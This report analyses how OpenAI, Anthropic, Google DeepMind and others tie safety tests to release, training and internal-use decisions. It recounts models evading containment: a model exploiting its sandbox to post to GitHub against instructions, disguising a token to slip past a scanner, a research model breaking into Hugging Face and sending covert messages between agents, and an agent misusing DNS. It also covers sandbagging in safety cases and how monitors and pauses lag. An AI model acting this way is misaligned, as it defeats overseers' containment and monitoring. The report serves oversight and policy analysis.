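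For GPT-5.6, OpenAI had concentrated on improving the classifiers, which this test leaves out, so the older models' low scores don't prove that it used to be careless. A model with weak refusals can still be acceptable if the classifiers catch what gets through, so a pass mark for refusals alone would be a poor rule. A better rule would apply to the whole system and specify, for example, how much money or skilled work an attacker must need to get sustained help with a serious attack.

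Even a test of the whole system has to cover every route to the model. OpenAI added a monitor that checks for unauthorised actions by Astra itself and can pause the conversation, but for some API requests it can only send an alert. OpenAI also warns that harm may occur before the monitor intervenes.

Some evidence suggests that safeguard tests influenced the timing of Astra's release. OpenAI used the delay before the release to strengthen and test the protections, but it didn't identify in its announcement the result that ended the delay.

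OpenAI has a good reason to keep some test details private, since they could help attackers, but publishing a pass mark would hardly help them. Knowing that a model had to refuse nine in ten prompts from a secret set would bring attackers no closer to writing a prompt that works. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that the leading companies' frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

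### Better than before, or good enough

A company can require its safeguards to be at least as good as earlier ones, or to reach a fixed level. Anthropic plans to keep its protections against known biological and chemical weapons at least as strong as the ASL-3 protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is a fixed standard without a number. xAI's 2025 limit was numerical, allowing answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries.

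A relative standard is much easier to test because staff can run the same attacks against the old and new safeguards without knowing how a jailbreak in a test translates into harm in the world. But the same level of protection doesn't mean the same level of risk. If a new model's forbidden answers are three times as useful to an attacker and the same share gets through, the expected harm triples. The original safeguards may also have been too weak, in which case later models could meet the standard and still be unsafe.

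FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to pay to jailbreak a model reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. GPT-5.6 Sol did well on this test despite refusing only 59% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreaks, which is further evidence that the refusal rate of one layer is a poor guide to the safety of the product.

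It is also easier to base a decision rule on a price than on a refusal rate, because people can compare a price with what an attacker could afford. Almost anyone planning a serious attack could afford $300. FAR.AI has proposed a minimum standard for all developers, consisting only of defences that some of them already use, so companies can't easily object that it is impossible to meet. But those defences may not be enough for a more dangerous model.

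Companies release models whose safeguards differ widely in strength. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, a single jailbreak attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance from Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Both models came out in November 2026. The fourfold difference suggests that the companies don't apply a common standard, though the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean greater danger, since the two models may not be equally useful to an attacker.

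Anthropic has since made its releases depend directly on its safeguards. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. To check whether Anthropic keeps to this, outsiders would need to know which test the filters must pass and with what score. Unless those details are public, the company could end the pause whenever it judged the filters to be better.

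### How serious a jailbreak is

Red-teamers with enough time will usually find some way past a model's safeguards. A company that refused to release any model with a known jailbreak might never release one, so it needs a way to separate trivial jailbreaks from dangerous ones. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common severity scale (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by how much ability it gives an attacker, how broadly it works and how easy it is to deploy.

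Anthropic's Fable 5 post includes an early draft of a scale with similar criteria, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It has five levels, from 0 for a merely informational finding to 4 for a critical one, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Raters consider:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of target or attack it works for
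- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily an attacker could discover it.

The scores add up to a provisional level, which raters can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, it stays at level 0 regardless of the other scores.

The rule against lowering the level only partly addresses Gleave's complaint that companies dispute the severity of reports, because a company that rates its own jailbreaks can still give them low scores at the start.

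A jailbreak's level also depends on whether other tools can do the same thing. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that let a model find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be level 0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

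Scoring a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already get elsewhere makes sense for a single known flaw but could be misleading as a measure of overall danger. If several companies release models that are equally good at hacking and equally easy to jailbreak, each jailbreak could receive a low score because it adds little to what the other models provide, even though attackers have become far more capable.

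Anthropic's draft also doesn't attach a required response to each level. A company could easily add one, for example by promising to switch off the affected ability if staff can't fix a level 4 jailbreak within a week.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Restricted access lets a company offer abilities that it can't yet safely offer to everyone. In April 2026, Anthropic was withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter reported that a "patchwork" of US government agencies could use it, including the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian government networks, could not, and the White House was still negotiating for access.

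Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy probably didn't require this restriction. The July version has no threshold for cyberattacks, and unless the version in force in April had one, no test of hacking ability could have triggered a rule. Anthropic did have a general duty to explain whether a model's benefits justified its risks, and limiting access was one way to meet it. The company seems to have been more cautious than its policy required, but the policy would also have allowed it to release the model to everyone.

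Capability tests could explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but not why one agency had access and another didn't, because a model's test results don't depend on who is asking to use it.

Anthropic gives a clearer condition for wider access in its Fable 5 post. Anyone can use Fable 5, but its classifiers are meant to block work that is useful to both attackers and defenders, such as developing exploits or breaking into a client's network to find its weaknesses. Anthropic expects to keep blocking this work until it has better controls to limit access to "known good actors". It could test such controls by, for instance, measuring how often they admit people they should reject.

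### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI's Daybreak programme is for qualified businesses and security practitioners doing authorised defensive work, according to an OpenAI help page. OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue provides general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, while Daybreak Red provides models trained specially for cybersecurity. Organisations apply on behalf of their teams. Individuals verify their identity and must also turn on extra account security to use Blue. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts that it considers high-risk.

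A small group of testers got Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first, with access through Daybreak Blue to follow. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, according to the news listing on its *Safety* page. This model probably belongs in the Red tier, where OpenAI puts its specialised cybersecurity models.

OpenAI compared Astra's performance under standard access and under the Blue tier. Blue raised Astra's completion rate from 2.4% to 92% on tasks that involved writing an exploit to prove that a flaw was real, and from 7.4% to 76.9% on simulated attacks of the kind that companies commission to test their own defences. But with Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests, which OpenAI takes as evidence that the tier still blocks work outside its intended scope.

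These results help OpenAI decide what each tier should include. To decide whom to admit, it needs to know how well its checks work. OpenAI recognises that someone could take over a trusted account or that an approved user could go beyond the approved work. Suppose 20 of 20,000 applicants are malicious and the checks reject 90% of those 20. Two malicious users would then get the 92% version. Red-teamers could estimate the real rejection rate by applying under false identities, but the system card doesn't report it.

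It also does not state what evidence would lead OpenAI to widen access. The company plans to do so in phases as its safeguards become more precise and its verification stronger. Until then, as OpenAI acknowledged to Axios, the limits also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to expanding subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services such as water and electricity. Tests of the model cannot determine who needs the tools, which is a separate question from how dangerous they are.

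### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google's reason for restricting access to Gemini 4 Carbon is harder to determine. When the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked the model first on its index on 28 October 2026, only selected users had access. A company may limit a launch because it has safety concerns, wants early feedback or is short of computing power. Another possible reason is that DeepMind had not yet approved the safety case that its framework requires for a model at a critical level. If so, Google could show this by publishing what was missing from the case and what later allowed wider access.

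### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone permanent access. Anyone can copy the files and run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't fix a weakness, ban a user or withdraw the model. The classifiers on the developer's servers don't screen the use of these copies, and users can retrain the model to stop it from refusing requests.

Refusal rates are almost irrelevant to the decision to release a model's weights. The developer needs to know what the model can do once a skilled team has removed its refusals, given it good tools and trained it further on the dangerous task. The developer should also allow for future techniques, because people will still have the weights when someone invents them. It should compare the model with existing open models too, since a model that is no more capable than those adds little risk.

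Publishing a model's weights also requires stronger evidence of safety because the developer can't undo a mistake. In the invented release decision, releasing a dangerous model meant a loss of 100 and caution meant a loss of 5, so caution was worthwhile if the chance of danger was above 5%. Suppose a company running the model on its own servers could spot misuse and withdraw the model after a fifth of the harm. Its loss would be 20, and caution would be worthwhile only above 25%. With open weights, the threshold would stay at 5%, so a test result that left an 11% chance of danger would be good enough for a release on the company's servers but not for publishing the weights.

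Open models also limit how long restricted access can protect people. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the UK government's AI Security Institute, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in the institute's internal tests in 2025, and the gap in cyber ability has since narrowed. The institute cautions that this doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But if the gap stays below six months, an open model could be as good at hacking as Astra by about March 2027. OpenAI's restrictions would have given defenders some extra time to prepare, and the value of those restrictions would depend on how well defenders used that time.

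### The UK test of December 2026

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute published the most demanding independent test so far of what Astra can do without its safeguards. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute's older simulated networks contain vulnerabilities that experts arranged into a chain of attacks. Zero Energy's designers instead worked through the likely threats, had the security design reviewed, and didn't deliberately leave a way in, so the model had to find its own.

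GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The institute put the model's median cost at $168.

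Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with 95% confidence, that the model would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions. But those conditions were easier than those in a well-defended company, because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the error can't explain the whole improvement.

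The institute had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and it states that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on. So the test provides no evidence about whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough, but it shows how much depends on them. If a model without safeguards can take over a network for less than $200, getting past the safeguards may account for most of an attacker's costs.

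The institute published these results almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release and about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's, so they couldn't have influenced either release unless OpenAI saw them earlier in private. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra Critical on its own evidence, and the institute said its results supported that rating for both models, so the classification didn't change.

The results could still matter wherever the safeguards would be weaker or absent. They could inform how tightly OpenAI guards the weights against theft and how many safeguards it relaxes in Daybreak Red. They would be more directly relevant to a developer considering whether to publish the weights of a similar model, because users could run that model in much the same condition as the institute did. A good score on Zero Energy would give that developer a strong reason not to publish.

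*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying that organisations that might be attacked must also reassess their resilience now. A company with a network like Zero Energy has good reason to stop relying on a sound design alone. It may want to pay for a team to monitor the network, but the institute would have to repeat the test with active defenders to show how much difference such a team makes.

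## Decisions about training and internal use

A company's own staff and systems have often been using a new model for weeks before the company decides which customers may use it. Filters and identity checks added at release can't prevent harm during that period. A thief could steal the model's weights, or the model could break out of its test environment or interfere with the company's research. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems used heavily inside an AI company might manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that risks now emerge during development.

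OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's precautions for this period. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), it gives three reasons for controlling models more tightly in research than after release. First, the models haven't finished their safety training. Second, researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than customers do, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Third, during training a model takes huge numbers of actions that no person checks one by one.

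A developer has to decide whether to start a training run, whether to continue it, when to let staff use the model for ordinary work, and how long to let it work unattended. The evidence for starting a run has to come from smaller or earlier models and from tests of the computers that will contain the new model, since the model itself doesn't exist yet. Once training is under way, staff can test the partly trained model and monitor what it does. Before using it for ordinary work, they can check how it behaves on realistic tasks. Before leaving it to work alone, they need to know how reliably a monitor would catch it misbehaving.

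### Letting staff use a model

OpenAI's safety overview describes an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends and can block the model from internal use. The test matters because, according to 日本時事新聞, a model that leaves the research environment gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure.

Before that happens, staff look for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. They also replay records of earlier work with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model tends to act in the same situations. Finally, they test how easy the model is to monitor. A model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat, for instance, is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing that down.

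Tests before internal use can miss serious problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI allowed limited internal use under monitoring, and staff soon saw behaviour that the existing tests had missed.

In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asks people to post results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub.

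In another case, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a scanner stopped it from using an authentication token, which works like a password. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them while its program was running, so that the scanner never read the whole token.

OpenAI paused access and used these failures to write new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, since each step can look acceptable on its own. To test the monitor, staff recreated some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

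A planned test informed the decision to let the model back in, but staff had discovered the problem by using the model. OpenAI gives no catch rate for the new monitor and doesn't specify what rate would have kept the model out. The severity ratings are also a matter of judgement. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on the machine it was using, and the command failed only because it timed out.

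OpenAI acknowledges that a model may also act differently in a replay, both by chance and because staff can't recreate the original situation perfectly. If the model doesn't misbehave in the replay, staff learn nothing about whether the monitor would have caught the misbehavior. OpenAI also found that when it improved a model's results on the tests based on real incidents, the model behaved more safely in actual use, which is good evidence that those tests reflect real behavior.

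### Safety cases for training runs

Safety cases are a natural way to organise the evidence for these decisions. They come from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that developers can use them for internal deployment too.

A safety case is harder to make for training because the system keeps changing. Engineers who certify an aircraft can assume that its design will stay the same, but a model in reinforcement learning may develop a new ability or undesirable behavior after its developer has written the safety case.

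OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September call for safety documentation before a developer continues a frontier run of this kind. They cover technical safeguards, operating procedures and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. For now, a developer could follow the guidelines and continue a run with documentation that falls well short of a safety case.

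Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, has proposed what a developer should have to show. A scheming model covertly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) concentrates on whether a model would try to subvert the methods its developer uses to align and control it. To continue safely, the developer must be able to claim that:

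- training gave the model no incentive for subversion
- strong tests and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it
- the model never attempted it during internal use
- staff would detect any reasoning about it.

A developer can't make all of these claims before letting staff use the model, because evidence about internal use exists only after that use begins. The list is therefore more useful for deciding whether to continue a run, widen access or train a successor. The claim that a model never attempted subversion also depends on how good the monitoring is, since a developer with poor monitors will find few attempts. OpenAI's long-running model would arguably have failed Apollo's standard, because it deliberately evaded a security scanner.

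### Which tests have a stated bar

OpenAI's November document adds safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. It relies more on alignment once staff take the model out of containment. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

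According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI will stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short of its standard. The newspaper's account of the alignment tests doesn't give the score needed to meet this standard.

The clearest thresholds apply to monitoring. If a model in training reaches the internet, OpenAI's monitoring system automatically calls the security team and stops the job. For other serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity after 30 minutes unless they have shown that the alert is false. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* makes this rule sound more automatic than it is by reporting that the process stops immediately at the 30-minute mark.

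A rule about internet access is easier to write than one about alignment, because people can usually agree on whether a model got online. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a mix of fixed tests, monitoring, simulated deployment and adversarial audits, in which testers try to bring out bad behaviour. A single cutoff for all this evidence would be hard to defend, but OpenAI could publish minimum standards for some of the fixed tests. For example, it could state the largest share of trials in which a model may bypass a security restriction and still be allowed out of the sandbox.

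A developer could decide whether to let a model work unattended based on how well the monitors perform. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes testing them on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and current internal activity. The company could require them to catch a given share of those incidents and attacks before it lets a model work alone for a day. Speed also matters, because the long-running model took an hour to find a way out of its sandbox. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system flagging concerning activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to investigate, so its response could take just as long.

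### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's rule requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model is significantly riskier, but staff can use the model before the analysis is published. Anthropic could make that determination well after staff start using the model.

The rule still creates some pressure to decide carefully, because people know they will have to defend the decision in public. But if the analysis turned out badly, the model might already have spent a month writing code for its successor.

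Anthropic's plan for preventing sabotage by its own models also relies on disclosure, with a promise to describe their abilities, tendencies and monitoring in its Risk Reports. The plan recommends that AI developers make a strong argument that their systems won't commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. The argument could include tests showing that a model can't commit sabotage unnoticed, evidence that it has no tendency to deceive people, and limits on what it can access.

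Anthropic expects to meet the recommended standard too, but won't guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. This would be a problem for any developer, because a test that a model can manipulate is a poor basis both for letting staff use the model and for a published analysis.

OpenAI's blocking test and Anthropic's publication rule would work well together. The test can keep a dangerous model away from staff, and a published analysis would let outsiders judge whether the company was right to approve a model for internal use.

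### What set off the pauses

Developers have also paused or delayed work before release. The table lists four cases from 2026, including the pause in access to the long-running model.

| Developer and date | What stopped | Trigger | Role of planned tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before late July | Internal access to the long-running model | Misbehaviour during limited use | Existing tests missed the problem; new tests helped OpenAI restore access |
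| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release; the largest planned run stayed on hold | The Hugging Face breach and early evidence about Astra | The breach happened during a planned test; tests also contributed to the Astra finding |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | Monitoring detected the problem |
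| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model | No incident | Nobody could test the model because it didn't exist yet |

The Hugging Face breach began in July during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. According to 日本時事新聞, the model mainly responsible was a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The model wasn't supposed to have internet access, and its agents weren't supposed to communicate with each other. But the agents left each other messages by writing files to an internal service that supplied software packages. The model also reached the internet through this service and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

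The service became unstable and stopped working on 4 July, and OpenAI began responding to a security incident the next day. The test was meant to measure how well the model could hack, but the breach mainly exposed the weakness of the environment around it. OpenAI's monitoring at the time also didn't cover every run in which a model used tools. Developers can only measure a model's hacking ability by letting it try to hack, so running such a test is itself a risky decision about internal use.

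Right after the incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later attributed its wider slowdown to both the breach and evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

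Planned tests had a clearer role in deciding when to resume. In August, OpenAI was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to study model behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. This approach is sensible because smaller-scale training can reveal problems at lower risk. But OpenAI's announcement didn't specify how much evidence it would need to start the run, so outsiders can't check whether the tests provided enough.

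The September pause began after an agent, during a training task that involved searching, exploited a badly configured DNS service to send questions to an outside chatbot. DNS is the system that matches internet names to addresses. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. If the alert was in the most serious category, staff were about two hours late for the 30-minute deadline that OpenAI had announced a month earlier.

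By November, OpenAI had a central system that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but someone may still take hours to give that order. The automatic stop for models that reach the internet addresses the September problem better because no one has to order it.

OpenAI also set its strongest models to attack the new containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (isolated computers simulated in software), reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate. Containment tests are well suited to decisions about training because any way out that a model finds is one staff need to close before training continues. A test in which no model finds a way out is weaker evidence, because a more capable model might find one.

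Anthropic, by contrast, delayed training without an incident prompting it. When it announced a pause in its general releases, it also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

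The fixed delay Anthropic announced has an advantage over OpenAI's pauses, which came after a model had got out of its environment. But it doesn't depend on a test result. The delay gives staff time to find problems, and whether it makes the next model safer depends on what findings would lead the company to extend it.

### Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case covering the internal deployment of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. Six outsiders reviewed the case over three months, each working about one day a week, and published their findings in April 2026. The reviewers came from SaferAI, Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and City St George's, University of London.

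*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) summarises DeepMind's argument that a misaligned AI would need two abilities to cause severe harm. These are stealth, the ability to act without its overseers noticing, and situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and what situation it is in. Its stealth would have to match that of the best humans. DeepMind then used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

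This argument doesn't require DeepMind to prove that the model has good intentions, which would be much harder. The conclusion also holds if either ability is missing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model has each ability. If the two are independent, the chance that it has both is 4%. But if the model deliberately did badly on both sets of tests, that chance could be much higher. The reviewers found that DeepMind hadn't ruled out this kind of sandbagging.

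They also disputed the claim that a model needs exceptional stealth to cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. In both cases, a single change got past ordinary controls and did severe damage without anyone having to hide anything.

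The CrowdStrike example is a strong objection if a $2 billion loss counts as severe harm. DeepMind's safety case didn't define the term, so the reviewers set their own thresholds, including a loss of more than $1 billion from a single incident. Knight Capital's loss was below that threshold. DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harm as significant harm to humanity, and the CrowdStrike outage might not meet that description. Both examples were accidents, so they show that ordinary oversight can fail to prevent large damage, but a model that deliberately caused harm repeatedly would probably need more stealth than one that did it once.

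The reviewers found little support for the related claim that ordinary oversight keeps human employees from causing severe harm. DeepMind mainly offered a short argument by analogy. Barrett and colleagues replied that AI systems work faster than people, can all make the same mistake at once, and may produce more output than anyone can check. Overseers also get tired of alerts and learn to trust automated systems too much.

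The reviewers found DeepMind's tests somewhat more convincing. They thought the tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't reliably stealthy or situationally aware on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked these abilities in real use, where it might have more tools and more information about its surroundings. They also argued that tests of behaviour can't by themselves justify a decision with such high stakes, because developers also need evidence about their own procedures and organisation.

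The safety case also left its scope unclear. "Internal deployment" could mean use by a few DeepMind researchers, or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom work on Search, Android and Chrome. A model that is safe enough for a small research group may not be safe enough to write updates for billions of devices. The reviewers also thought the case needed an expiry condition, because it depends on the model lacking some abilities that developers are actively trying to improve.

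The reviewers compared the safety case with DeepMind's framework and the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standards of a high-stakes deployment decision and set out to show that the model was unsafe. The gaps they found are serious if DeepMind relied on the case to deploy the model, but many are to be expected if it was an early experiment in writing safety cases.

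Phuong clarified DeepMind's main claim before the review began, and the company had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests, which made the review possible, and said that the gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

The reviewers might have finished sooner with closer contact. They wrote that they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information before doing more work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by the research organisation GovAI, recommends giving outside assessors employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, because tests through a public interface can't show how the developer uses its models internally. It also recommends that these assessments be continuous, with detailed reports at least every three months. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded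 assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026.

Quarterly reports would often come too late to affect a decision. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model, less than a third of the time the DeepMind review took. GovAI therefore also recommends a clear way for assessors to escalate urgent concerns. To affect a decision about internal use, an assessor would need to reach someone with the power to stop the model while staff are still deciding.

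## Tests whose results changed no decision

Even if a test finishes in time and the right people see the result, the company may go ahead as planned. That is often the right decision, and a reassuring test was still worth running if a worse result would have stopped the release.

Other tests had little or no chance of changing a decision. Models may have become too good for the test, or the company may have already made the decision as a precaution. The company may never have decided what to do about a bad result, or the result may have arrived too late. Sometimes the result is bad and the company releases the model anyway. These problems need different remedies. A harder test can replace one that has become too easy, but it won't help a company that has no plan for acting on the result.

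### Tests that models have outgrown

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email or web page so that a model reading it will obey them. OpenAI has dropped two of its older tests for these attacks because recent models saturate them. On a newer test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 99.99% on a related test, in which users try to override a developer's instructions, and OpenAI considers that test saturated too.

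A harder test suggests that the problem is further from solved than these scores imply. Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected attacks on Astra and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts at a given scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A near-perfect score can also come from fewer independent trials than it seems to. On 29 September, OpenAI launched "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and handle email and other recurring work. It tested them in 100 simulations, each with 500 emails, 166 of them attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. But attacks within one simulation probably tend to fail together, so it is safer to count each simulation as one trial. Zero successes in 100 trials would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with attackers succeeding in up to about 3% of such simulations. That rate would matter for an agent that reads someone's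 email all year.

Saturation limits tests of ability more than tests of safeguards. Once models score near the top of a hacking test, later models are unlikely to score low enough for the test to rule out danger. For this reason, OpenAI has retired two tests that it used for the High level in cybersecurity. One of the tests it added for Astra is already nearly saturated. In that test, models must work out how 262 program files function without seeing the source code. Astra solved 99.2% of them when given four tries, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

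A saturated safeguard test can still show when a new model does worse than the last one. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks on new models to check for this, and found no significant declines with Astra. The prompt injection tests OpenAI dropped could have served the same purpose, probably with little extra effort.

### Questions that the company has already settled

OpenAI already treats its leading models as High in biology, so its tests for that level now have little effect on the rating. Astra scored above three of the four cutoffs, and the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each scored above two, but all three models got the same rating.

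GPT-6 Luna came closest to a different result, scoring 38.6% on the questions about unpublished lab protocols, where the cutoff was 36.4%. But it also scored 49.1% on the virology questions, where the cutoff was 31%, so a slightly lower protocol score would be unlikely to have led OpenAI to lower the rating.

OpenAI did use the same scores to decide that GPT-6 Luna didn't need separate testing for the Critical level, because it did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests. A test that can't change a model's rating may still let a company skip more expensive ones.

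Anthropic also carries some decisions over from one model to the next. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model that Anthropic released in two forms with different levels of safeguards, as it had done with earlier models of the same class. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic would probably reconsider this arrangement only if a new model in the class did very badly on capability tests.

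The main finding about a less capable model may be that it raises no new questions. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model, so its policy did not require a separate public analysis for the release.

Companies can also revisit an earlier decision and keep it. In June 2026, Meta tested Muse Spark Contemplating and found that the safeguards it used for Muse Spark were still adequate (Meta, 2026). It cited the new model's strong record of refusing dangerous requests in chemistry and biology, and released the model. The tests didn't change the safeguards, but they were probably relevant to the decision, because a sharp drop in refusals would have undermined Meta's stated reason for keeping the safeguards the same.

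### Results with no stated consequence

OpenAI's Production Benchmarks test its models on difficult requests based on real conversations. OpenAI introduced them because models were scoring close to the maximum on the older tests. It runs them without the outer layers of safeguards, to make sure that the model's own behaviour meets "our safety bar". OpenAI gives no figure for this bar in its account of the tests. It reports that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, but that comparison doesn't show what score the bar requires.

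Many of the alignment tests also have no stated limit for an acceptable result. In one, a model working on an office task is supposed to respect a barrier, such as an access-denied error. Astra looked for a way around the barrier in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI may have been right to tolerate 19%, since most of these situations had low stakes and other safeguards might have stopped the model, but it doesn't specify what percentage would have been too high.

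To test for AI self-improvement, OpenAI asked models to find 41 real bugs in its research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, or 32 bugs. OpenAI reports that this is below its threshold for the High level, but its discussion of the result doesn't give that threshold, so readers can't tell from it how far short Astra fell.

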